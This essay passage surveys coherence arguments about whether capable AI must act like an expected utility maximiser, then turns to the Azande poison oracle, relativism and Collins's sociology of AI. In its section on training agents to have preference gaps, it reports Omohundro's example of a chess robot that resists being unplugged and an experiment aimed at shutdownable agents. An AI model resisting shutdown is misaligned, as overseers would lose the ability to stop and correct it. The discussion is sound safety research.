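To see how the construction works, suppose the best possible prize is a bicycle, the worst is an umbrella, and a radio falls in between. We assign the bicycle a utility of 1 and the umbrella 0. The radio's utility is the probability at which the agent is indifferent between a radio for certain and a gamble that gives a bicycle with that probability and an umbrella otherwise. Suppose it is 0.6. Now take a lottery with equal chances of a radio and an umbrella. By independence, we can replace the radio with the gamble the agent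 finds equally good, which leaves a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of a bicycle. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of a bicycle, which is its expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery with the bigger chance.

Money pump arguments aim to show that a rational agent should satisfy the axioms, and are separate from the proof. Gustafsson finds such arguments compelling for the first three axioms and claims less for continuity.

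### Yudkowsky's inference about capable machines

The best-known application to AI is Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). It opens with someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Trading on these preferences leaves them with their original slice and a penny less. Yudkowsky then extends the idea from rankings to quantities. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 1 orange and 5 apples, 3 fewer apples than she started with. Her first trade made sense only if an orange was worth at least 4 apples to her, and her second only if it was worth 2 apples or fewer.

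Yudkowsky's other main example is a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for one child and passes up a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. Once no such improvement is left, he will spend as though he had set a roughly constant price per life, apart from complications when an option costs more than the remaining budget. This is true even if he has never thought of a price or finds the idea offensive.

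Yudkowsky makes the same "as if" claim about machines. People are unlikely to catch a much more intelligent machine in an exploitable inconsistency, because it could notice any flaw that we could, so to us it will look like an expected utility maximiser. He concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if a machine goes in circles because the circle is too hard for it to detect, we probably won't detect it either.

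In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales calls this a "surprisingly simple argument" for a prediction about systems that nobody has built yet. The argument is attractive because we otherwise know very little about how such systems would behave.

The argument requires the machine to have some reason to avoid exploitation. Bostrom's agent that never meets a clever bookmaker has little reason to make its preferences coherent. Levine suggests that competition could produce apparent coherence instead. Agents that pay to cycle through the same trades get poorer, so over time the survivors may be those that look like maximisers, whether or not anyone designed them that way. This is plausible for trading programs, but less so for a system whose developer covers its running costs and replaces it after a few months for unrelated reasons.

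### Shah's twitching robot

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepts that a superintelligent machine will look like an expected utility maximiser but denies that we can learn anything from this. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, as long as the function applies to whole histories of the world and not just to its state at one moment. One such function assigns 1 to the history in which the agent does exactly what it does and 0 to every other history.

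Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A". Both maximise a utility function of this kind and nobody can exploit them, but neither has a goal in any ordinary sense. A reader wondered whether the robot might gather resources to keep twitching, as Omohundro's chess robot would gather them to keep playing. Shah replied that the utility function is only our description of the robot. If its motors are wired to a random number generator, it won't gather resources.

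We can use the same trick to defend the agent in the money pump. Perhaps the agent that paid 3 to get A back most prefers the history in which it makes those three trades. We can say it lost something only if we assume that it cares about what it ends up with and not about how it got there.

Shah also asks us to imagine a world without chance, in which a machine can predict exactly what will happen. Most of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are about lotteries, so they hardly matter there. The axiom that remains is transitivity, which requires a machine that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. If AI is dangerous, it should still be dangerous in that world, but it would be very strange if transitivity alone made it so. Shah does expect people to build goal-directed systems, but he thinks the reasons are what people want from AI and how they train it.

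In 2026, Yudkowsky replied that Shah had missed the point. He argued that developers train AI by reinforcement learning, which grades a system on later outcomes, so a strategy that runs in circles gets a lower grade. Training would therefore remove any preference for histories full of circular trades, as evolution did in animals. Another participant answered that this adds the missing premise that the machine cares about outcomes, but that the premise needs its own defence. He imagined a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market who don't care how much pretend money they end up with and want the prices to show funny numbers like 69 and 666. Their market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. A third participant objected that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to whoever traded consistently. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for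 goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah that coherence arguments give a push towards consistently favouring certain outcomes.

I̶n this dispute, Shah is right about the theorem, and Yudkowsky has a good argument about training.

Developers do reward AI agents for finishing tasks, which is a reason to expect the agents to steer towards outcomes. But Levine points out that a system trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, especially in conditions unlike those of its training. Training on outcomes could therefore produce a system that is very good at finishing tasks but has no single utility function covering everything it does. Only measuring a model's preferences can settle whether it has such a function.

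### Thornley's preference gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he reviews the theorems that writers on AI safety cite for the claim that an agent must either look like an expected utility maximiser or risk following a dominated strategy, and finds that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention dominated strategies. Some related arguments do, but they concern an agent's beliefs and put no limits on its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

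Thornley argues that completeness is not trivial, even though an agent offered two things has to do something, because there are two ways to have no preference between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap violates completeness.

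An agent with a gap in its preferences seems vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose an agent holds A+, which it prefers to A, but has no preference between B and either of them. A trader offers to swap B for A+, and the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. The trader then offers to swap A for B, and the agent may accept again. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with A when it could have kept A+.

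But the agent didn't have to accept either trade. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has traded A+ for B refuses A and keeps B. It still has a gap between A and B, because it could have taken A if it had started with B and never seen A+.

The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Such an agent gives up A+ only if it could end up with something no worse than A+. Suppose the rule then excluded B for being worse than A+ and left only C, which was worse than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A+. Every option would then be worse than A+, so the agent would not have given up A+.

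Some readers thought that following the rule meant filling the gap in the agent's preferences, since the agent behaves as if it preferred B to A. But it does so only after turning down A+, so no single ranking of A+, A and B explains its choices in both situations. One reader suggested a compromise in which the agent in effect picks one of several utility functions at random at the start and keeps it until the trading ends. Such an agent would look coherent within any one sequence of trades but inconsistent across several.

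The rule depends on memory. An AI agent that begins every session with no record of the last one couldn't apply it across sessions, and a patient trader could exploit that.

### Yudkowsky's demand for an example

Yudkowsky objected that a rock can't be money-pumped either, because it has no preferences. He wanted to see a powerful agent that didn't maximise expected utility and still couldn't be money-pumped. Thornley restated the case of A+, A and B in general terms. Yudkowsky then asked him to describe what such an agent would do and to say, "Lo, see how it is incoherent yet not dominated!" Someone replied by asking what "incoherent" meant, since the discussion would be circular if it only meant not maximising expected utility.

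Another participant came closer to what Yudkowsky wanted, with an agent that prefers one basket of fruit to another only if it has at least as many of each fruit and more of at least one. Suppose this agent has 3 apples and 1 banana and swaps them for 1 apple and 3 bananas. Someone then offers to swap those for 2 apples and 1 banana. Following Thornley's rule, the agent refuses, because it has already turned down a basket with one more apple. On another day it starts with 1 apple and 3 bananas, gets the same offer, and accepts. It never ends up with a basket worse than one it could have had, yet no utility function over baskets fits its choices.

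The example meets Yudkowsky's demand as he worded it, but it doesn't show that a powerful agent would be like this. One participant thought that anyone trying to build the most powerful agent possible would probably get something close to an expected utility maximiser, and Thornley said this could well be right. He rejects the further claim that a powerful agent that starts with gaps in its preferences will later be driven to close them. That is Omohundro's claim about self-repair, and Thornley's rule answers it well in the case of gaps, because an agent that isn't losing anything has no reason to change.

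Thornley is less confident about transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might pick C, pay a penny to swap C for B, and pay another penny to swap B for A. If it had known about the later offers, it would have chosen A at once. Thornley at first thought it fair to assume this foreknowledge, since a loss due to ignorance doesn't show that an agent's preferences are flawed. He later doubted that the assumption suits predictions about real machines, which won't always know what they will be offered. He concluded that advanced AI may have transitive preferences after all, but noted that Bales was working on considerations against this conclusion.

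### A scientist who looks for aliens

*Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* offers a different answer to Yudkowsky. It argues that a superintelligence must be able to make new discoveries, and that an agent looking for something unknown cannot rank its options coherently. Its example is a scientist deciding whether to search for alien life, which might lead to an invasion, a peaceful first contact, or only a Nobel prize. The scientist ranks these outcomes far apart but sees no difference in how well the arguments support each, so the search has no fixed place in the ranking. But a scientist who values the search for its own sake loses nothing by choosing it, so the strategy isn't dominated.

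The example does not show incoherence. Expected utility theory ranks gambles, and a gamble can have a single place in the ranking even if its possible outcomes are far apart. Buying a lottery ticket is not incoherent just because the ticket might win a fortune or nothing. Valuing the search for its own sake is also an ordinary final goal, which a utility function can include. An expected utility maximiser often has good reason to investigate the unknown, as Good's account of when information is worth gathering implies. For example, the van driver checks the bridge before setting out without knowing what the check will show.

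The essay's best point anticipates part of this reply. The essay denies that the scientist faces a lottery, because nothing supports one set of probabilities over another, and it calls averaging over the possibilities arbitrary. If the scientist really has no probabilities, there may be no fact about whether the search is better than a safer project, even with a small bonus added to one of them. The scientist would then have a preferential gap, and the example would be a realistic case of what Thornley described. This would not show that every discoverer must have such gaps, since a scientist can also make a rough guess at the odds and revise it later.

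Readers of the essay mostly had trouble with its formal model, in which one function sorts signals from the world into categories, a second relates the categories to one another, and a third ranks possible plans. One reader couldn't work out what the third function was ranking, and expected preferences to be about states of the world, not the data used to estimate them. The author replied that nobody can rank states of the world, only representations of them. Another reader asked whether the real obstacle was undecidability, the fact that no procedure can settle every mathematical question. The author thought this was a related but separate problem, because the essay is about uncertain inputs and undecidability arises even when the inputs are known perfectly.

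### Training an agent to have gaps

Thornley thinks preferential gaps could be useful. In *The Shutdown Problem*, a later post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, he proposes giving agents incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being switched off. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged because it can win more games if it runs longer. An agent with a preferential gap between running for a shorter time and a longer time would not use resources to run longer, though it could still try to do well in whatever time it had.

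Thornley, Alexander Roman and colleagues tested a simple version in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). They trained small agents to collect coins on a grid, where an agent could lengthen a round by pressing a button that postponed its shutdown. The reward for each round depended on the value of the coins the agent collected, as a share of the most it could have collected in a round of that length. The reward shrank if the agent kept choosing the same length over a series of rounds. The agents learned to collect coins effectively and to choose between short and long rounds roughly at random.

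Because the reward counts only the share of available coins, adding coins to the long rounds does not make them more rewarding. This distinguishes a gap from indifference, since an indifferent agent would take the long round as soon as it offered one more coin. But the agents were tiny, and the experiment does not show that the method would work on a system that can plan in the open world. Shah's point also applies to these agents, because they were learning to maximise a reward over a whole series of rounds. A utility function over histories therefore describes them well, even though no utility function over the coins and length of a single round does.

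## The Azande poison oracle and the case for socially constructed rationality

Money pump arguments treat consistency as a requirement for any agent. The Azande, a farming people of Central Africa, held beliefs about witchcraft that seem to contradict one another. When an anthropologist pointed this out, they saw the contradiction and carried on as before. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether the Azande were making a mistake, and some have used the case to argue that standards of good reasoning depend on the community.

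The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard spent about twenty months with the Azande of southern Sudan in the late 1920s. The Azande blamed most misfortunes on witches. In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), he gives the example of a granary that collapses on people sitting in its shade. The Azande knew that termites eat through the supports and that people sit under granaries to escape the heat. Witchcraft explained why the granary fell when those people were beneath it, which a European would call a coincidence. The Azande did not use witchcraft to explain everything. In an earlier article, *Witchcraft* (1935), he notes that they blamed bad workmanship on incompetence and would not accept witchcraft as an excuse for lying or adultery.

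### Consulting the oracle

Azande men gave poison to chickens to find out who was bewitching them. The poison, benge, was a red powder made from a forest creeper. Evans-Pritchard took a sample to England, and its properties resembled those of strychnine, according to Eva Gillies's introduction to the abridged edition of his book, published in Brazil as *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande* (2005).

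The men met away from their homes, often at the edge of the fields, to keep the consultation secret and to avoid witchcraft. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* describes one of Evans-Pritchard's photographs, in which an operator named Bandutua holds a chicken's beak and pours in the liquid. The operator was often a boy of 12 to 16, because boys could be relied on to have kept the taboos on sex and certain foods. A questioner sat nearby and addressed the poison inside the bird, going over the facts as carefully as he would in a prince's court.

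An important question required two tests. To find out whether a man had committed adultery, for example, the questioner told the poison to kill the first bird if the man was guilty and to spare it if he was innocent. He then tested that verdict on a second bird, telling the poison to spare it if the verdict was right and the first bird had died, or to kill it if the verdict was right and the first bird had lived. The verdict counted only if one bird died and the other survived.

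Suppose the poison's effect doesn't depend on whether adultery took place, so every bird has the same chance p of dying, whatever the question. A guilty verdict requires a death and then a survival, which has probability p(1 − p). An innocent verdict requires a survival and then a death, which has the same probability. A valid verdict is therefore no more reliable than a fair coin toss, however strong the poison. The two tests contradict each other with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 when p is 0.5, 0.58 when p is 0.7, and never less than 0.5. Evans-Pritchard observed contradictions in nearly half of all double tests.

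The Azande expected this. In one session Evans-Pritchard attended, a man called Bamina wanted to know where he could live without dying. Two birds died, one meaning that he would die in his new homestead and the other that he would die in his old one. A third survived, so he would be safe in Ndoruma's settlement, but the confirming bird also survived, which cancelled the answer. Somebody suggested the oracle was tired, like a chief who had been hearing cases for hours. Somebody else thought it had foreseen a serious misfortune short of death and was trying to warn Bamina.

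Evans-Pritchard lists eight explanations that the Azande gave when the oracle failed. The gatherers might have picked the wrong kind of creeper for the poison or angered the owners of the forest. Someone might have broken a taboo. Witches, sorcerers or ghosts might have interfered, or the poison might have been too old or overused. The Azande also tested doubtful batches. At full moon, a man might tell the poison to kill a bird if he was going to fly up and spear the moon that day. If the bird died, they concluded that the batch was bad.

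This is a sensible control, similar to what a European chemist would do to check whether a test gave false positives. But the Azande drew conclusions only about the batch. If a prophecy failed, they explained the failure "by reference to another mystical notion", as Evans-Pritchard put it. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) quotes this phrase to show how a closed system of thought accounts for its own failures. The oracle's failures therefore seemed to the Azande to confirm their beliefs about witchcraft, sorcery and taboo.

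### Why a witch's whole clan are not witches

The best-known contradiction concerns inheritance. The Azande believed that witches carry a physical substance in their bodies, which sons inherit from their fathers and daughters from their mothers. French (2011), in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande*, sets out the argument that seems to follow:

- All witches, and only witches, have the substance.
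- A witch's children of the same sex always inherit it.
- The men of a clan are related to one another through the male line.
- Therefore, if one man in the clan is a witch, all of them are.

Strictly, the argument also needs the premise that nobody acquires the substance in any other way. With that premise, a single man without the substance would also clear his whole clan. The Azande sometimes cut open a corpse to look for it. If a clan had produced one witch and one corpse without the substance, it would follow that every man in the clan both was and was not a witch.

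Evans-Pritchard wrote that "Azande see the sense of this argument but they do not accept its conclusions". In practice, they regarded only a known witch's close paternal relatives as witches. A family could also say that the witch must have been a bastard, and so no relation of theirs, or that a man might inherit the substance and have it stay "cool" all his life. Usually the question did not come up, because people asked the oracle whether a man was bewitching a particular person at that moment, not whether he was a witch. If he was not bewitching that person, they had no interest in whether he had the substance.

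Secrecy hid a similar problem about revenge. When a man died, his relatives used magic to kill the witch they held responsible. That person's relatives then blamed the death on another witch and took revenge in turn, so one family saw as murder what the other saw as just punishment. Few people could compare the two accounts because each family kept its victim's name secret. The princes could, since their oracles confirmed every act of revenge. When Evans-Pritchard asked Prince Gangura about this contradiction, the prince smiled and admitted that all was not well with the system.

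Some philosophers have thought that the Azande had a different logic. As French recounts, Cooper proposed in 1975 that they used a logic with a third truth value, "indeterminate", and applied it to claims about inheriting the substance because nobody could test them. Salmon replied that the Azande did not treat the matter as indeterminate, because they had opened bodies and found no substance, so they knew that not everyone was a witch. On Salmon's reading, they reasoned in the ordinary way. The conclusion was false, so one of the premises had to be false, and they said that the substance might be cool or that only close relatives inherited it. Jennings objected that these were individuals' answers to an anthropologist's question, not established Zande doctrine. In Jennings's view, people avoid contradictions because of the practical trouble they cause. Nobody can both take an umbrella and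 leave it at home, but a contradiction about a witch's remote cousins causes no such trouble.

The double test is good evidence against a special Zande logic. When the birds gave both "guilty" and "not guilty", the Azande discarded the verdict, which suggests they thought the two answers could not both be true. They also accepted each step of the inheritance argument but rejected its conclusion, as most people do with a similar argument about a heap of sand. Most people agree that taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap, and deny that a single grain is a heap, but cannot say which removal made the difference.

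### Evans-Pritchard's verdict and Winch's reply

Evans-Pritchard had no doubt that the Azande were wrong about witches, and wrote in the 1935 article that a witch "has in fact no real existence". But he thought it useless to argue with people about witchcraft, "because intellectually it is perfectly coherent". He thought the Azande reasoned very well within their beliefs but could not reason against them, because they had no other terms in which to think. Joanna Overing, in an *Introduction* to the later debate, says he held that Zande beliefs obey universal laws of logic but are mistaken.

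The philosopher Peter Winch attacked this position in "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964). *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014), a blog post on the essay, points out that Winch objected to Evans-Pritchard judging witchcraft as though it were a scientific theory, not just to his disagreeing with the Azande. According to Lukes, in *Synopsis of Winch*, Winch thought that a European who pressed Zande thought to a contradiction, "where it would not naturally go", was the one who had misunderstood. The Azande were not trying to explain the world as scientists do. Their rites might express a recognition that life is subject to chance, and give people a way to deal with resentment and misfortune so that life could go on.

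Some of Evans-Pritchard's evidence fits this well. People gave the oracle the names of neighbours they were on bad terms with. A man whom the oracle accused of making someone ill said that he was sorry and had known nothing about it, and blew water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill, which ended the matter. In effect, the oracle gave the two people an occasion to make peace. Evans-Pritchard used the oracle to run his own household during his stay and found it as satisfactory as any other method he knew.

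But the Azande also wanted to know things. When Bamina asked where he could live without dying, he presumably wanted a true answer. Evans-Pritchard reported that "the test of magic is experience", and that the Azande insisted on proof that magic worked before they used it. People can use a practice both to express an attitude to misfortune and to make claims about what will happen, and Winch's reading works only for the first use.

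Winch was less of a relativist than many of his readers. Lukes quotes him as rejecting the "extreme Protagorean relativism" that would follow if people's ideas did not have to be checked against an independent reality. He also thought that the need for consistency limits how much another people's reasoning can differ from ours, although we can learn what counts as consistent for them only by studying their way of life. He drew on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared ways of using words to games with different rules. *Understanding a Primitive Society*, a reply to Winch's paper of the same title, questions whether this comparison can protect a practice from outside criticism. People had used it to defend religion, and others had suspected them of trying to evade criticism.

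### From adding 2 to relativism

Winch's essay concerns one people's practices. The general argument for relativism begins with arithmetic.

In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher shows a pupil how to write out a series by adding 2, and checks the pupil's work on numbers up to 1,000. Told to continue, the pupil writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that this is going on in the same way. The pupil's earlier work fits both the rule "add 2" and the rule "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". The teacher can explain the rule, but the pupil may apply the explanation in an unexpected way too.

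People are disposed to make slips, so what a pupil would write is not always what the pupil should write. A disposition to write certain numbers therefore doesn't seem to settle which rule the pupil was following. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke concluded that we can speak of a correct continuation only where other people are there to check it, because a pupil considered alone has no way to tell being right from seeming right.

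This step is weaker than it looks. A community has also done only a finite number of sums, so its past practice is consistent with endlessly many rules, just as the pupil's is. And if everyone in a village made the same slip in a long multiplication, most of us would want to say that they had all got it wrong. Other readers of Wittgenstein, such as John McDowell, draw a different lesson from the pupil: we often grasp a rule without interpreting it, so the problem of choosing among interpretations need not arise.

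Lewis Carroll supplied another step in the argument in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but it does not yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept that if the first two statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees, has Achilles write this down as a third premise, and still does not accept the conclusion. Achilles now needs a fourth premise to connect the first three to the conclusion, and then a fifth. He can never finish, because no list of premises makes anyone draw a conclusion. To persuade the Tortoise, he would have to rely on the habit of inference that it lacks.

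Justifying logic by using it is circular, and Susan Haack showed in 1976 that a bad rule can be justified in the same way. One bad rule is "from 'if P then Q' and Q, infer P", which would let us infer from wet streets that it has rained, even if someone has just washed them. Its defender can say, "If my rule is reliable, it will sometimes lead to true conclusions. It does sometimes lead to true conclusions. Therefore it is reliable." This argument uses the rule it defends, so it is a good argument by that rule.

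Barry Barnes and David Bloor, sociologists of science in Edinburgh, used considerations like these in "Relativism, Rationalism and the Sociology of Knowledge" (1982). They called logic "a learned body of scholarly lore, growing and varying over time". People everywhere are taught some ways of reasoning, and when someone asks why those ways are right, the answers run out or become circular. Barnes and Bloor concluded that no standards are rational in themselves, only accepted as rational locally. This relativist claim is the strongest of the three claims about social construction.

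They were making a claim about how to explain beliefs, not saying that all beliefs are equally true. Iseda, in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, lists the rules that Bloor laid down for sociologists of knowledge: look for the causes of belief, explain true and false beliefs alike, use the same types of cause for both, and apply all this to sociology itself. A sociologist who follows these rules cannot explain belief in the oracle by upbringing but belief in strychnine by the fact that strychnine is a poison. In both cases, the sociologist has to ask what made the belief credible to the people who held it.

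This is a useful rule of method because it stops historians from treating the winning side's beliefs as if they needed no explanation. But it does not establish that reasons are valid only locally. A sociologist could find that the same kinds of teaching and trust led one community to believe in strychnine and another to believe in witches, and still think that only one of them had good evidence. The Tortoise is also doubtful support for relativism, because it draws no conclusions at all and so doesn't offer a rival way of inferring things that another community might share.

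### Does relativism refute itself?

Protagoras held that things are for each person as they seem to that person. Plato objected that this doctrine would then be false for everyone who disagreed with it. The same objection applies to relativism about communities. If standards of reasoning are valid only where people accept them, then so are the standards by which Barnes and Bloor argued for relativism. A community that believes some standards are valid everywhere could reject relativism and be right by its own standards, which are the only ones that apply to it if relativism is true.

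Barnes and Bloor accepted this. They said that relativists, like everyone else, prefer some beliefs to others and defend their preferences with arguments that people around them find convincing, but don't claim that those arguments would hold for any mind. This position is consistent, so the relativist claim survives the charge of self-refutation. It may even persuade universalists, since an argument like Carroll's starts from standards that universalists already accept. But relativists who take this position can no longer say that universalists are mistaken, except by local standards.

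Relativists have more trouble accounting for critics within a community. If "rational" means locally accepted, then a lone Zande who decided the oracle was worthless would have been irrational until enough neighbours agreed. Evans-Pritchard met a few people who thought the system of revenge fallacious, and it is odd to say they were wrong merely because there were few of them. It is also unclear whose acceptance counts. Married men controlled the oracle and used it to settle charges of adultery. Women were forbidden to consult it and, according to the men, hated it. Commoners hardly ever put a nobleman's name to the oracle. A relativist can reply that communities also have standards for criticising and changing their standards. They do, but then the critic would be right before the neighbours agreed, and "rational" would no longer mean what the community accepts at the time.

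### What translation requires

Evans-Pritchard had to understand what the Azande were saying before he could say that they had different standards. The philosopher Martin Hollis argued that such understanding is possible only if the translator and the speakers already share many beliefs and rules of reasoning. To find out which words mean "chicken" and "dead", a translator has to assume that people who look at a dead chicken in daylight will generally believe it is a dead chicken. The translator also has to assume that they won't assert and deny the same thing at once, or no word could be identified as "not". Hollis called these shared beliefs and rules a bridgehead, from which a translator can go on to interpret less familiar beliefs, such as those about witches. He and Steven Lukes edited *Rationality and Relativism* (1982), which included Barnes and Bloor's essay.

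Barnes and Bloor denied that there was any bridgehead. They pointed out that children learn a first language without translating it from another, and that an anthropologist can learn in the same way. Even simple words divide the world differently from one language to another. The Karam of New Guinea use the word *yakt* for most birds and for bats, but not for the cassowary, a large flightless bird.

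The example gives them little support. To find out what *yakt* covers, someone had to show the Karam a bat and a cassowary, or ask about them, and understand whether the answer was yes or no. The Karam and their visitors sorted animals differently, but they agreed about which animal they were looking at. Someone who learns the word as a child does must also respond to much the same things as the teachers, which the pupil who wrote 1,004 did not do.

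Donald Davidson took the argument further in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). We have to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." A yawl is a similar boat with its smaller mast further back. Your companion may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use the word "yawl" for ketches. You can decide between these only by assuming that most of your companion's other beliefs are true and consistent. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, though Davidson thought we have no choice about making it. If hardly any of someone's sentences agreed with what we believe, we would have no grounds for saying they were speaking a language.

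Davidson's argument rules out a people who have beliefs but share none of our standards of reasoning. It allows for the Azande, who can disagree with the English about witches because the two peoples agree about chickens, granaries and termites.

A weaker form of relativism survives even if all human communities share some ways of reasoning, because a relativist can still ask why sharing them makes them valid. Perhaps people reason alike because they have similar brains. Davidson would reply that we could not recognise creatures who lacked these ways of reasoning as having beliefs at all. This establishes a limit on what we can understand, but philosophers still disagree about whether it also shows that the shared standards are correct.

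### Methods that fail by anyone's aims

Engineers use aerodynamics to design aeroplanes. Iseda remarks that if they used crystal-ball gazing instead, the aeroplanes would not fly. People who want an aeroplane to fly have the same reason to prefer aerodynamics, whatever community they come from.

Bamina similarly wanted to stay alive, but if a valid verdict is no more accurate than a coin toss, the oracle could not tell him where to live. Suppose someone had kept a list of 100 valid verdicts on whether particular people would fall ill within a month. About 50 would have been right, however common illness was. If only 10 of the 100 people fell ill, someone who always said "no" would have been right 90 times without poisoning any chickens.

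The relativist can answer that keeping such a list and drawing conclusions from it is a way of reasoning that a community may or may not accept. But the Azande accepted much of it. If four medium-sized chickens in a row survived the poison, they stopped the session and later threw the poison away. They generalised from several birds to a batch, but not from many batches to the oracle. Evans-Pritchard thought they would have seen through the oracle if they had. One can therefore criticise it by standards the Azande already used. The relativist would have to say it is only a local opinion that these standards should apply to the oracle as a whole, which seems to me the least plausible claim that relativism requires here.

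The oracle does better if its purpose was to settle quarrels. A coin toss can end a dispute fairly because neither side can influence it, and the oracle's double test similarly stopped strong or weak poison from favouring anyone. The Azande also kept seeking such verdicts without the poison. Markó reports in *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic* that benge has since disappeared and that the Azande have adopted a neighbouring people's oracle, in which the operator cuts a chicken's throat and reads the answer from where and how the body comes to rest. How well a method works depends on what people want from it, and communities differ in what they want. But a community's approval of a method does not make it any better at achieving a given aim.

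### Reasoning in company

None of these replies counts against the historical claim that particular people with particular interests put together the concept of rationality, or against the practice claim that people learn from others how to reason and reason well mostly when they do it with others. Iseda points out that science can be social in this sense, as the work of a community with its own norms and ways of making decisions, and still be thoroughly rational.

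Robert Brandom gave the practice claim a philosophical basis in *Making It Explicit* (1994). A parrot trained to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red does not understand the word. A person who says a door is red is committed to its being coloured and not green, and owes a reason if challenged. Other people keep track of these commitments and hold the speaker to them. For Brandom, to reason is to take part in this exchange of giving and asking for reasons.

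In Brandom's view, the community does not decide what is correct. Each participant distinguishes between what others think follows from a statement and what really follows from it, and can apply this distinction to everyone else at once. A lone critic of the oracle could therefore be right. A castaway can also reason alone for years, since Brandom's view requires only that the castaway first learned to reason among other people.

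In "Why do humans reason?" (2011) and *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber use psychological evidence to argue that reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and to judge their arguments. This would explain why people who reason alone tend to collect support for what they already think, and why people are better at finding faults in someone else's argument than in their own.

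One of their main examples is a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Only about one person in ten solves the puzzle alone, but about three quarters of small groups solved it in an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil.

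In another experiment, Mercier and colleagues showed people their own earlier arguments but presented them as someone else's. Among those who did not notice the switch, more than half rejected their own argument, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. Discussion also improved answers to simple reasoning problems among K'iche' Maya speakers in Guatemala, so the benefit is not confined to university students in rich countries. The benefit does depend on disagreement, because people who agree from the start often just give one another more reasons for the same view.

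When a group works on the card puzzle, one member who sees why the 7 matters can usually persuade several others who were sure that it did not, and the majority seldom talks that member out of the right answer.

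## How physicists dismiss a fringe paper, and whether a language model can

The British sociologist Harry Collins takes the practice claim further than Mercier and Sperber do, and applies it to machines. He argues that knowledge belongs to groups, and that a computer cannot match human judgement until it has a place in a group. Much of his evidence comes from about 45 years of studying the physicists who detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time.

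### Knowledge that belongs to groups

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) describes human intelligence as a property of societies. A society consists of groups within larger groups. For example, gravitational-wave physicists are a group within physics, and physicists are a group within science. Children pick up their language and a sense of truth and lies at home, learn more specialised skills at school, and may later train for a specialist group. Their knowledge depends on the groups they have lived in, much as a thermometer's reading depends on the liquid around it.

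Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down, and perhaps cannot. Collins calls it relational tacit knowledge when it is unwritten only for the time being. For example, when scientists first built a certain type of high-voltage gas laser, those who worked from circuit diagrams naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept one wire short, which turned out to be essential, though people could do it without knowing why it worked. Collective tacit knowledge is harder to write down because it depends on the social setting. Unlike a soldier's salute, which repeats one movement, a greeting that suits one occasion may seem hostile or mad on another.

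The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known earlier critic of AI, argued in 1967 that computers need bodies to be intelligent. Collins thinks they need a society, and only enough of a body to take part in it. His example is a woman called Madeleine, who had never fed herself or reached for anything, yet spoke eloquently and was very well read.

For most of his career Collins has used constructivism only as a method, much like Bloor's rule of explaining true and false beliefs in the same way. But in slides for a 2016 talk, he wrote that his work on AI needs "a principled rather than a methodological social constructivism". A method for studying machines cannot support a prediction that machines outside society will fail, because that prediction requires knowledge to really depend on social groups. His principle is still weaker than Barnes and Bloor's relativism, since he claims only that,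 in the short term, scientific findings are agreements among scientists. In the same slides he concedes that his critique of AI may be "becoming less secure".

### Eight reasons for ignoring a paper

Gravitational-wave detectors such as LIGO in the United States send laser light down long tubes, normally with the air pumped out, and look for tiny changes in the distance it travels. For a study published in 2014, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper, written by a university physics professor, which argued that such detectors could not work. One of the group remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." But they all recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it.

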